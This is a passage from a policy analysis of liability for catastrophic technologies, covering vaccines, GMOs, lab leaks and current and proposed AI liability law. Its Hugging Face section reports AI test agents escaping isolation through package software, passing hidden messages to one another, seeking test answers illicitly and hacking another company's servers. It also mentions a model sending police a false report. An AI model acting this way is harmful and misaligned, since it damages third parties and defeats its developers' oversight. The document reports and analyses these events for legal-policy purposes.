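The bankruptcy argument is also weaker for large companies. The biggest American owner has about twenty reactors, so its premiums would come to a little over $3 billion, and it could afford to pay much more. The argument doesn't justify the present figure either, because Congress could raise the maximum premium to $500 million per reactor without changing the yearly limit. The total would then rise to about $48 billion, and no owner would pay more in any one year. Owners would need about twenty years to pay, so the government would have to advance much of the money, and some reactors would close before their owners had finished paying.

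## Liability for vaccines and genetically modified organisms

The United States has no general liability law for biotechnology comparable to the Price-Anderson Act, under which people harmed by a reactor accident would claim compensation regardless of which company was at fault. Someone who reacts badly to a measles vaccine claims from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines, but someone who reacts badly to a COVID-19 vaccine has to apply to a government office that rejects nearly all applicants. A farmer whose harvest mixes with an unapproved genetically modified crop sues the company that developed it.

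### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers. Officials already knew liability was a problem. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes a memo from that January, before the outbreak, warning that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business.

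In August, the U.S. Congress passed the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*, which made the federal government the only party that people harmed by the vaccine could sue. They could sue on any ground that state law would have allowed against the maker, including strict liability. The makers gave up any profit on the vaccine, much as DuPont had at Hanford. But their protection was narrower than DuPont's, because the government could recover its payments from a maker or clinic that had been negligent or had broken its contract.

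More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the government halted the programme in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness that can cause paralysis. Roughly 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid around $90 million. In many cases, the only issue was whether the vaccine had caused the illness. Judge Suttle had to decide this in the case of John Padgett, who fell ill 16 weeks after his injection.

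This arrangement was workable because the government had ordered every dose, the programme had an end date, and the government could afford the claims. AI development meets those conditions only where a government commissions the work. A government that took on liability for a commercial chatbot would be insuring a product it did not order or control.

### A fund for childhood vaccines

The 1976 law was a stopgap, and Congress took ten years to replace it. By then, parents were suing over the whooping cough part of the combined vaccine DTP. According to the Supreme Court, its makers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

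The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most of these claims out of the ordinary courts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the procedure. Makers pay a tax into a trust fund, set at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine covers. An injured person files a petition against the health secretary and does not have to prove that the maker was careless. One of up to eight special masters, who act as specialist judges, decides the petition.

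What a claimant must prove about cause depends on an official table of injuries. If someone develops Guillain-Barré syndrome between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccine, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. Someone who fell ill after 16 weeks, as Padgett did, would have to prove cause with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and plausible timing.

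Awards cover medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The estate of someone who died receives $250,000. Congress has never raised these $250,000 amounts, and inflation has removed about two-thirds of their value. The fund pays reasonable legal fees, even for many claims that fail. A claimant can reject the decision and sue the vaccine's maker, or withdraw the claim if 240 days pass without a decision.

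HRSA, the health agency that helps run the US vaccine injury compensation programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that claimants had filed 30,096 petitions by August 1, 2026. The programme had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360. It had paid claimants about $5 billion, an average of $378,000 for each compensated petition, and lawyers another $650 million. A case usually takes two or three years. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of compensated petitions is not a count of proven vaccine injuries. Since 2006, the programme has compensated only about two petitions per million doses distributed.

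The scheme now mainly serves adults, who accounted for about 94% of petitions in the 17 months to November 2025 (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). More than three-fifths of all compensated petitions have involved flu vaccines. Many recent claims are for shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which cost less to compensate than brain damage in a child.

The tax is a weak incentive for safety because it is the same whether a vaccine injures one person in a million or ten. But it keeps the fund solvent. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the balance at $4.66 billion in September 2025. That year the fund received $131 million from the tax and $169 million in interest, and the programme spent $314 million.

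### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents petitioned the federal vaccine injury program for compensation, but shortly before they filed, the health department had removed her seizure disorder from the table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, and they lost. They then sued the vaccine's maker, arguing that it should have sold a safer version.

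The 1986 Act bars damages for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. The family argued that a side effect is avoidable if a better design would have prevented it. In 2011 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two, holding that the Act rules out every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Claimants who have been through the compensation programme can still sue over a badly made batch or inadequate warnings.

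Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now make companies improve their designs, because the FDA does not require a vaccine to be the safest one possible. This is a real problem, but the DTP vaccine shows why juries are poorly placed to solve it. Its replacement causes fewer reactions, but protection fades sooner, and whooping cough has since become more common. A jury considering one injured child would see the benefit of the newer design much more clearly than the risk that shorter protection poses to other children.

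The same liability shield would be much harder to justify for AI. Many of the worst fears about AI concern its design, including how developers train a model and what they let it do. No American agency approves that design before release.

A tax could finance a similar fund for AI, since a few companies sell most access to the strongest models. But an injury table requires a stable product and years of statistics on similar injuries. AI developers replace their models every few months, and one model can cause many kinds of harm. A single AI disaster could also empty the fund, whereas vaccine injuries lead to claims one person at a time.

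### Disputes over the fund in 2025 and 2026

Politicians can also change who gets paid by changing the table. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary since 2025, wants the fund to cover more conditions, including autism, although no credible evidence links autism to vaccines. About one in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis. If a tenth of the autistic children born each year received the programme's average award, the cost would be about $4.4 billion a year, nearly the whole fund. The Washington Examiner opinion article *RFK Jr.'s vaccine crusade put critical program and public health in danger* says Kennedy has dismissed four of the nine members of the commission that reviews proposed changes to the table.

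Other changes could take vaccines out of the scheme. In January 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, but President Trump ordered a similar one in August, according to AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) considers what would happen if Kennedy then removed the flu vaccine from the table, though it is unclear whether he has the power to do so. People injured by the vaccine would lose access to the fund but could sue the makers directly, and the makers might still owe the tax. KFF Health News' *Kennedy's Anti-Vaccine Strategy Risks Forcing Shots Off Market, Manufacturers Warn* reports fears that bankrupting or shrinking the fund would expose makers to enough liability to drive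 them out of the market, the problem Congress set out to solve in 1986.

### Emergency immunity under the PREP Act

Worried about bioterrorism and pandemic flu, Congress gave companies much broader protection in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. Once the health secretary declares that a vaccine, drug or device is needed for an emergency, its makers, distributors and users are immune from almost all lawsuits over injuries it causes, except for "willful misconduct". According to Carrier Management (2020), Senator Edward Kennedy called the law a Christmas present for drug companies and "a bag of coal" for everyone else.

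Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. By June 1, 2026, they had filed 14,760 claims, nearly all about COVID-19, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The programme had decided 8,004, found 149 eligible and paid 90. Payments totalled just over $13 million by March, and about three-quarters were under $10,000, according to KFF.

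The approval rate is under 2% partly because the programme rejected 2,673 claims for missing the one-year deadline and 3,081 for lacking medical records. Among claims that were either found eligible or rejected for insufficient proof or no covered injury, the approval rate is about 8%, still far below the childhood programme's rate of about half.

| | Swine flu law, 1976 | Childhood vaccine law, 1986 | PREP Act, 2005 |
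|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The federal government | A fund financed by a tax on vaccines | The federal government, if Congress provides money |
| Who decides | Federal courts, if the claim does not settle | Special masters, with appeals to judges | Health department staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Time to claim for an injury | Two years | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
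| Pain and suffering | As state law allowed | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's legal fees | Come out of the award | Usually paid by the fund | Not covered |
| Maker's remaining exposure | Repaying the government for its own negligence | Suits over bad batches or warnings, after a petition | Suits for wilful misconduct |

Under the 1986 law, victims gave up most of their right to sue in return for a lighter burden of proof, a free lawyer and a fund with money in it. Under the PREP Act, they gave up more and got a small chance of a usually small payment. Defenders can point out that companies delivered COVID-19 vaccines within a year and that fear of lawsuits might have delayed them, but generous compensation would not have weakened the companies' immunity. If half of the 11,055 claims about COVID-19 vaccines had received the childhood programme's average award, the cost would have been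 about $2 billion, compared with the roughly $25 billion the government spent buying the vaccines.

The health department has started to address one of the programme's weaknesses. Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reported in July 2026 that the department planned in November to propose a table of injuries presumed to be caused by COVID-19 vaccines.

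Immunity under the PREP Act is workable because officials name the products and the emergency, and regulators review the products' safety, even if quickly. An AI tool that the government urgently needed to repair hospital computers might meet those conditions, but frontier AI in general does not. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also doubts that public money should underwrite private AI risks when AI, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. This objection is strongest against the PREP Act and the 1976 law, since a tax on the vaccines pays for awards under the 1986 law.

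### StarLink corn and LibertyLink rice

American farmers have no compensation fund for contamination by modified crops, so they have relied on ordinary lawsuits. A company that became part of Aventis developed StarLink, an insect-resistant corn. In 1998, regulators approved it for animal feed but not for people, because its insecticide might cause allergies. Farmers planted it on less than 1% of the country's corn land, but it still got into the food supply. In September 2000, campaigners found it in taco shells, and food companies recalled about 300 products.

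Government scientists tested blood from 17 people who had reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the protein. The main damage was to farmers, because foreign buyers turned away from American corn. Aventis and its partners paid $110 million to settle with farmers who had grown other corn, and $9 million to settle with consumers.

The farmers first had to overcome the economic loss rule, under which a careless company usually owes strangers nothing for purely financial harm. In 2002 a federal judge in Illinois allowed claims from farmers whose own corn was contaminated, because that counted as property damage, but not from farmers who had only received a lower price.

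Bayer bought Aventis's crop business that year and inherited a larger contamination problem. In 2006 the US Department of Agriculture announced that traces of an experimental LibertyLink rice had turned up in the commercial supply, years after field trials ended. Regulators saw no danger to health, but Japan and the European Union restricted imports and prices fell. The department never established how the rice got there. Bayer lost several court cases, including one in Arkansas where the jury awarded $48 million, mostly in punitive damages. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers.

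Ordinary liability worked fairly well here because a genetic test could identify each crop, one company had developed it, market prices helped measure the losses, and the company could pay. Harm from an AI model running on its developer's own servers may also be traceable to one product and one developer, but harm from an altered copy of a public model often will not be. The largest developers could pay $750 million, but they might not be able to cover the cost of an AI catastrophe.

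### Germany's cap and the Supplementary Protocol

Germany passed a law on genetic engineering in 1990, before it had commercial genetically modified crops. Anyone who runs a genetic engineering laboratory or releases a modified organism is strictly liable if the organism's modified properties injure someone or damage property. This liability is capped at €85 million per incident, but a negligent operator can owe more under ordinary law. If a modified organism caused the damage, courts presume that the modification was the cause, and victims can demand information from the operator. Once regulators have approved a product for sale, product liability law applies instead, and the producer cannot argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

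Later rules also protect neighbouring farmers who can no longer sell their harvest as organic or free of modified material. If several growers might be the source, the neighbour can claim from any of them. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld these rules in 2010, but they have barely been tested in practice because no one has grown modified crops commercially in Germany for more than a decade. Liability may have discouraged planting, though consumer hostility and a national ban on the main modified corn probably mattered more.

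The cap is plausible for an accident at one laboratory or field but would be much too low for frontier AI, since California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of property damage. The presumption about cause would suit AI better, because a developer knows far more than a victim about why its model behaved as it did.

Countries have agreed on few common rules about liability for genetically modified organisms. The Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, covers significant damage to biodiversity from modified organisms that cross borders. A national authority can order the operator to contain and repair the damage, or do the work itself and recover the cost. Depending on national law, the "operator" can be the developer, exporter, importer or carrier, among others. Each country also decides whether to cap liability, grant exemptions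 or let victims bring private claims. The United States is not a party to the protocol.

This approach suits damage that an official can measure and someone can repair, such as modified plants spreading through a nature reserve. An AI equivalent could make a developer pay to clean up hacked computers, but it could not recall a copied model or undo a death.

### Outbreaks from laboratories

Safety committees review many dangerous experiments before they start, but no dedicated fund compensates the public if a laboratory causes an outbreak. Victims usually have to prove where the microbe came from. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox after working above a laboratory that studied the virus. A court acquitted the university of breaking safety law because prosecutors could not prove how the virus had reached her. Her husband later received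 £25,000.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from Pirbright, an English site that a public research institute shared with the vaccine company Merial. Investigators recognised the strain, which both had used, but could not tell which had released it. The government paid for the animals it slaughtered. Farmers who could not move or sell their healthy animals sued the site's operators, but a judge rejected their claims in 2009 because the losses were purely financial.

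Some outbreaks are easier to trace than others. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released brucella bacteria through its exhaust. More than 10,000 people tested positive, and the cases clustered near the factory, which paid compensation. For COVID-19, investigators still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved. Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China in 2025 for hoarding protective equipment. An appeals court had already dismissed the state's claims blaming China for starting the pandemic, because foreign governments are largely immune from such suits.

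Even if victims could prove that a laboratory caused a pandemic, the damage could cost trillions of dollars, far more than any laboratory could pay. An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's control could present the same problem. The evidence might be better, because a developer can record what its models do during testing, while a virus that escapes a laboratory leaves no such record. But the developer would be the likely defendant, and its records would help victims only if the law required it to keep them and hand them over.

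## Who pays for harm from AI under present law

The United States has no special accident law for AI, as it does for nuclear reactors and childhood vaccines. People harmed by an AI system must rely mainly on negligence and product liability law, which state courts developed for cases such as road accidents and faulty machinery.

### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

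Reasonable care is hard to define for AI because the industry has few settled practices to judge a developer against. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

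Fault may also be divided among the developer that trains a model, the business that builds it into a service, and the user who tells it what to do. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for deciding which of them pays. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but it did not have to consider the liability of the company that made the software.

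Suppose an AI agent running a warehouse starts a fire that does $10 million of damage next door. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the model's developer and 80% to the warehouse company, which is bankrupt. In California the neighbour can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, but in Florida usually only $2 million. The developer's contract with the warehouse company might let the developer recover some of that money, but it cannot limit the neighbour's claim, because the neighbour never signed it.

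A claim against the developer is harder to win when a user deliberately misuses the AI, because courts often treat the user's crime as the real cause of the harm unless the developer should have foreseen it. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be liable for misuse in the same way that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by intruders if the plant's security was inadequate. This standard would be harder to meet for a model with hundreds of millions of users than for a fenced site, though a developer that knows about a particular user's threats has much less of an excuse.

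### Whether an AI system is a product

In many states, claimants who allege a bad design must show that a safer one was feasible, which is close to proving negligence, even though product liability is often described as strict. Claimants must also show that what hurt them was a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software might be one.

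The leading chatbot case was brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she objected to ideas in the conversations. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. The judge also kept Google, which had close ties to the company behind the app, in the case.

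That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the developer shapes its conversations by designing the model. An appeals court might have clarified the distinction, but Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

State governments have since brought many of the largest cases. Kentucky was the first state to sue over a chatbot, in a case against Character.AI's owner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults. These are still accusations, and money that a state wins does not automatically go to the people who were hurt.

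### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that had fewer safeguards than its public products. It involved no conversation or customer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to internal software that supplied agents with code packages. The agents had no direct internet access, but this software did, and they found ways to send requests through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another.

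An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the package software, and OpenAI rebuilt it without realising that the agents had been using it to communicate and reach the internet. Tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were doing both again. Some were stuck on very difficult test problems and looked for the answers elsewhere. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, exploited previously unknown flaws in the platform, and took control of several of its servers.

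The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says its own alert on July 19 led it to discover its connection to the attack. California alleges, citing OpenAI's earlier claims, that the company found out when Hugging Face told it. By either account, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

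California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face by its AI agents. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Other targets included the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

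OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. This may be a fair complaint, but it is a weak legal defence. A common practice can still be careless, and the more widely developers know about a danger, the easier it is to argue that an accident was foreseeable.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total penalty would be at most $200,000. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw misleading statements, it could reach $2.5 billion.

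Four advocacy groups want similar court orders against five developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also lists incidents at other companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Private claimants cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

### A claim by Hugging Face

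Hugging Face's chief executive has said the company is not suing OpenAI over the hack (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). It instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the AI agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). But Hugging Face could have brought a negligence claim, and California law would probably have governed much of it.

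**Duty.** Californians generally owe a duty of ordinary care to anyone they might foreseeably injure. An AI developer testing hacking tools can foresee injury to other computer systems. But the economic loss rule can bar claims for purely financial harm, as it did for some of the StarLink farmers' claims. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to reject claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the surrounding Los Angeles neighbourhood.

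The best evidence of a breach of duty is that OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before the attack, and the company restarted the tests without fixing the problem. Cutting the package software off from the internet, or watching it closely, would have been a small burden compared with the risk. OpenAI could answer that it had isolated the agents, closed the routes it understood, and faced previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. It has since tightened isolation and monitoring, but California courts do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

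**Cause.** This break-in is unusually easy to trace because Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and OpenAI has records of the agents' written reasoning. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

It would be much harder to prove that OpenAI trained the model badly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged an agent's misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months and require deep access to the developer's systems. Hugging Face could avoid that question by arguing only that OpenAI failed to contain its agents.

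When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it could not yet identify the model used in the attack and left open the possibility that someone was using a public model without restrictions. If that had been true, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue, even with excellent records of the attack.

Loss is the weakest part of Hugging Face's claim. The company found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire investigators. A court might consider these costs purely financial. In 2003 the California Supreme Court refused to treat unwanted emails as damage to Intel's computers, because the machines still worked normally. That was a different kind of claim, and Hugging Face has a better argument, since it could not safely use the compromised servers until it had rebuilt them. The $100 million request was an opening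 demand and does not measure the company's loss.

A jury could also reduce any award if it thought that Hugging Face had left its systems too exposed.

Product liability would help less, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only and OpenAI had never put it on the market. Computer crime laws, which let some victims sue, generally require intentional or knowing access, and OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. One agent described the plan in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", but it is unsettled whether a court would treat that as the company's knowledge.

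A different theory would make OpenAI pay without proof that its staff were careless. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group sued in September, arguing that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents". But the law treats an agent as a person, and American courts have usually treated software as a tool. To accept the theory, courts would have to change that view and decide what it means for a program to commit a wrong.

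On the public evidence, Hugging Face would have a good chance of proving carelessness and causation, but would face a serious dispute over whether its costs are recoverable. Victims of later incidents may have less evidence. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). But California alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

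### How company form changes who pays

OpenAI's corporate structure would hardly matter to a claim by Hugging Face, because OpenAI can afford any plausible award, but it would matter a great deal in a catastrophe.

Suppose OpenAI's agents cause $500 billion of damage and bankrupt OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation. The victims would be ordinary creditors, ranking behind any lenders with a claim on particular assets. Microsoft would lose its investment, but being a shareholder would not make it liable for anything more. The victims also could not sue over OpenAI Group's balancing duty, because only shareholders can enforce it.

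The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is a more promising defendant. California has sued it alongside OpenAI Group, and the Florida Attorney General also lists the two separately. The Foundation would not be liable just for owning shares, but it might be liable for its own carelessness. It has a committee that can halt a release, and American courts sometimes hold those who carelessly perform a safety role liable if others rely on them. A parent company can also be liable if it runs the dangerous activity itself.

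This gives a nonprofit a reason to supervise safety less closely, because closer supervision may make it easier to sue. Even a successful suit might recover little, since most of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, which might be worth nothing after the bankruptcy. A penalty against the Foundation today would come from funds meant for charity.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be an even poorer source of compensation, because its one share gives it no claim on profits. Victims would have to seek payment from Anthropic and its insurers, as they would if the trust did not exist.

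The advocacy groups sued two SpaceX subsidiaries that develop AI, but not SpaceX itself, which limited liability might protect. Courts seldom set that protection aside without evidence of abuse, but they are more suspicious when a company tries to shield itself from existing claims. Johnson & Johnson tried three times to settle claims over its talc by putting a subsidiary created for the purpose into bankruptcy, and judges rejected every attempt.

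Executives are liable for wrongs they personally take part in. Florida has sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But Delaware lets a company cover its directors' and officers' costs and damages in outsiders' lawsuits if they acted in good faith. So while the company is solvent, suing its executives mainly adds pressure rather than increasing the money claimants can recover.

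### The AI LEAD Act and Europe's new rules

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle some of these questions nationally. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A business that deployed an AI system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use contracts to waive users' rights. The bill has not passed, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, which is also when Durbin retires.

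The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, unless they use it only for work.

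Victims still have to prove a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and a developer that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A developer cannot escape liability for a defect merely because it arose in a later update under the developer's control. In most countries, the developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

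The directive would not help a victim like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and OpenAI had not put its internal model on the market. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped businesses as well as individuals by making it easier to get evidence and prove causation in negligence cases. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European businesses therefore still depend on each country's negligence law.

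### Proposals to limit liability

In February 2026 an Illinois senator introduced a bill, SB 3444, that would have given developers much more protection. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026).

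Under the Illinois bill's thresholds, a careless developer whose model injured 99 people could have owed all of them damages, but if it injured 100, the developer might have owed nothing. The Price-Anderson Act also limits liability, but it provides a fund for victims, whereas the Illinois bill would have provided only a document published on a website.

OpenAI backed the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a different bill, with public safety plans, incident reports and liability for certain harms to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the first bill's liability shield was "pretty indefensible". OpenAI later disowned that provision. There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability, since a company may avoid useful work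 if one accident could destroy it, but that does not justify leaving victims with nothing.

At first the Trump administration favoured liability over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's AI task force said that companies must act to remedy "any and all harm" from their models. On November 12 it changed its position, as Eastland points out, and advised agencies to be more lenient with companies.

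The November advice concerns regulatory liability, meaning the penalties and orders that federal agencies can impose. It does not cancel a victim's right to sue or stop a state from enforcing its own laws, and California filed its case four days later. Taking away victims' claims nationally would require an act of Congress. The advice could still affect those claims indirectly. Victims will find it easier to prove what happened if companies tell agencies more and the agencies publish what they learn, but will have to find the evidence themselves if the reports stay secret and the agencies investigate less.

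## Proposed liability and insurance rules for AGI developers

Two researchers have proposed detailed liability rules for AI accidents, which American law lacks. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois liability shield, wants developers to pay for the catastrophes they risk as well as the harm they cause. Cristian Trout, a policy researcher who has since joined an AI insurance company, would adapt the rules that govern nuclear reactors to AI. Both would make developers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance, but they disagree mainly about whether to cap that liability.

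### Weil's damages for near misses

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that they should treat frontier AI development the same way. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that ran the usual tests might escape liability even if it had good reason not to release the model at all. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that negligence law rewards only established precautions, so it gives developers little reason to invent better ones.

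Strict liability would still not cover losses too large for the company to pay. Weil would address those losses through punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's actual loss, usually to punish especially bad conduct. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Because nobody could collect that money after the catastrophe itself, Weil would award it to the hundred victims now, at $20 million each.

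His general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one victim's punitive damages. N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, here $2 billion. CP is that victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer should have expected from accidents small enough to compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

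Suppose the AI's deception injured 50 of the patients and an ordinary dosing error injured the other 50. Deception might have an EP of 1 and the dosing error 0.2, so EA is 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $33 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer now has more to gain from preventing deception.

CT can be hard to estimate. If the trial had a one-in-ten chance of causing this harm, the expected compensable loss was $1 million, and the formula raises the original award to $200 million per patient. Without that increase, the developer would treat the catastrophic risk as a tenth of its real size. Weil suggests using the harm a system has actually done as the estimate, but that works only if such harm was nearly certain.

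The method also needs near misses to be common. The largest catastrophe that punitive damages can cover is the biggest insurable loss multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. Weil said in an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion, although his original paper assumed $1 trillion. With a $10 billion limit, punitive damages could cover a $100 billion catastrophe if there were ten near misses for each catastrophe, or a $10 trillion one if there were 1,000.

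Existing law is a serious obstacle to the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts normally require proof of malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could provide. A legislature could drop this requirement, but a constitutional limit would remain. The US Supreme Court has suggested that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss are constitutional, and Weil's example uses 200 times, although he points to some precedents for high multiples.

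### Trout's nuclear-style law

Trout's plan covers only "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by cost, type of failure or target, such as a power grid. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, and the law would cap its total liability.

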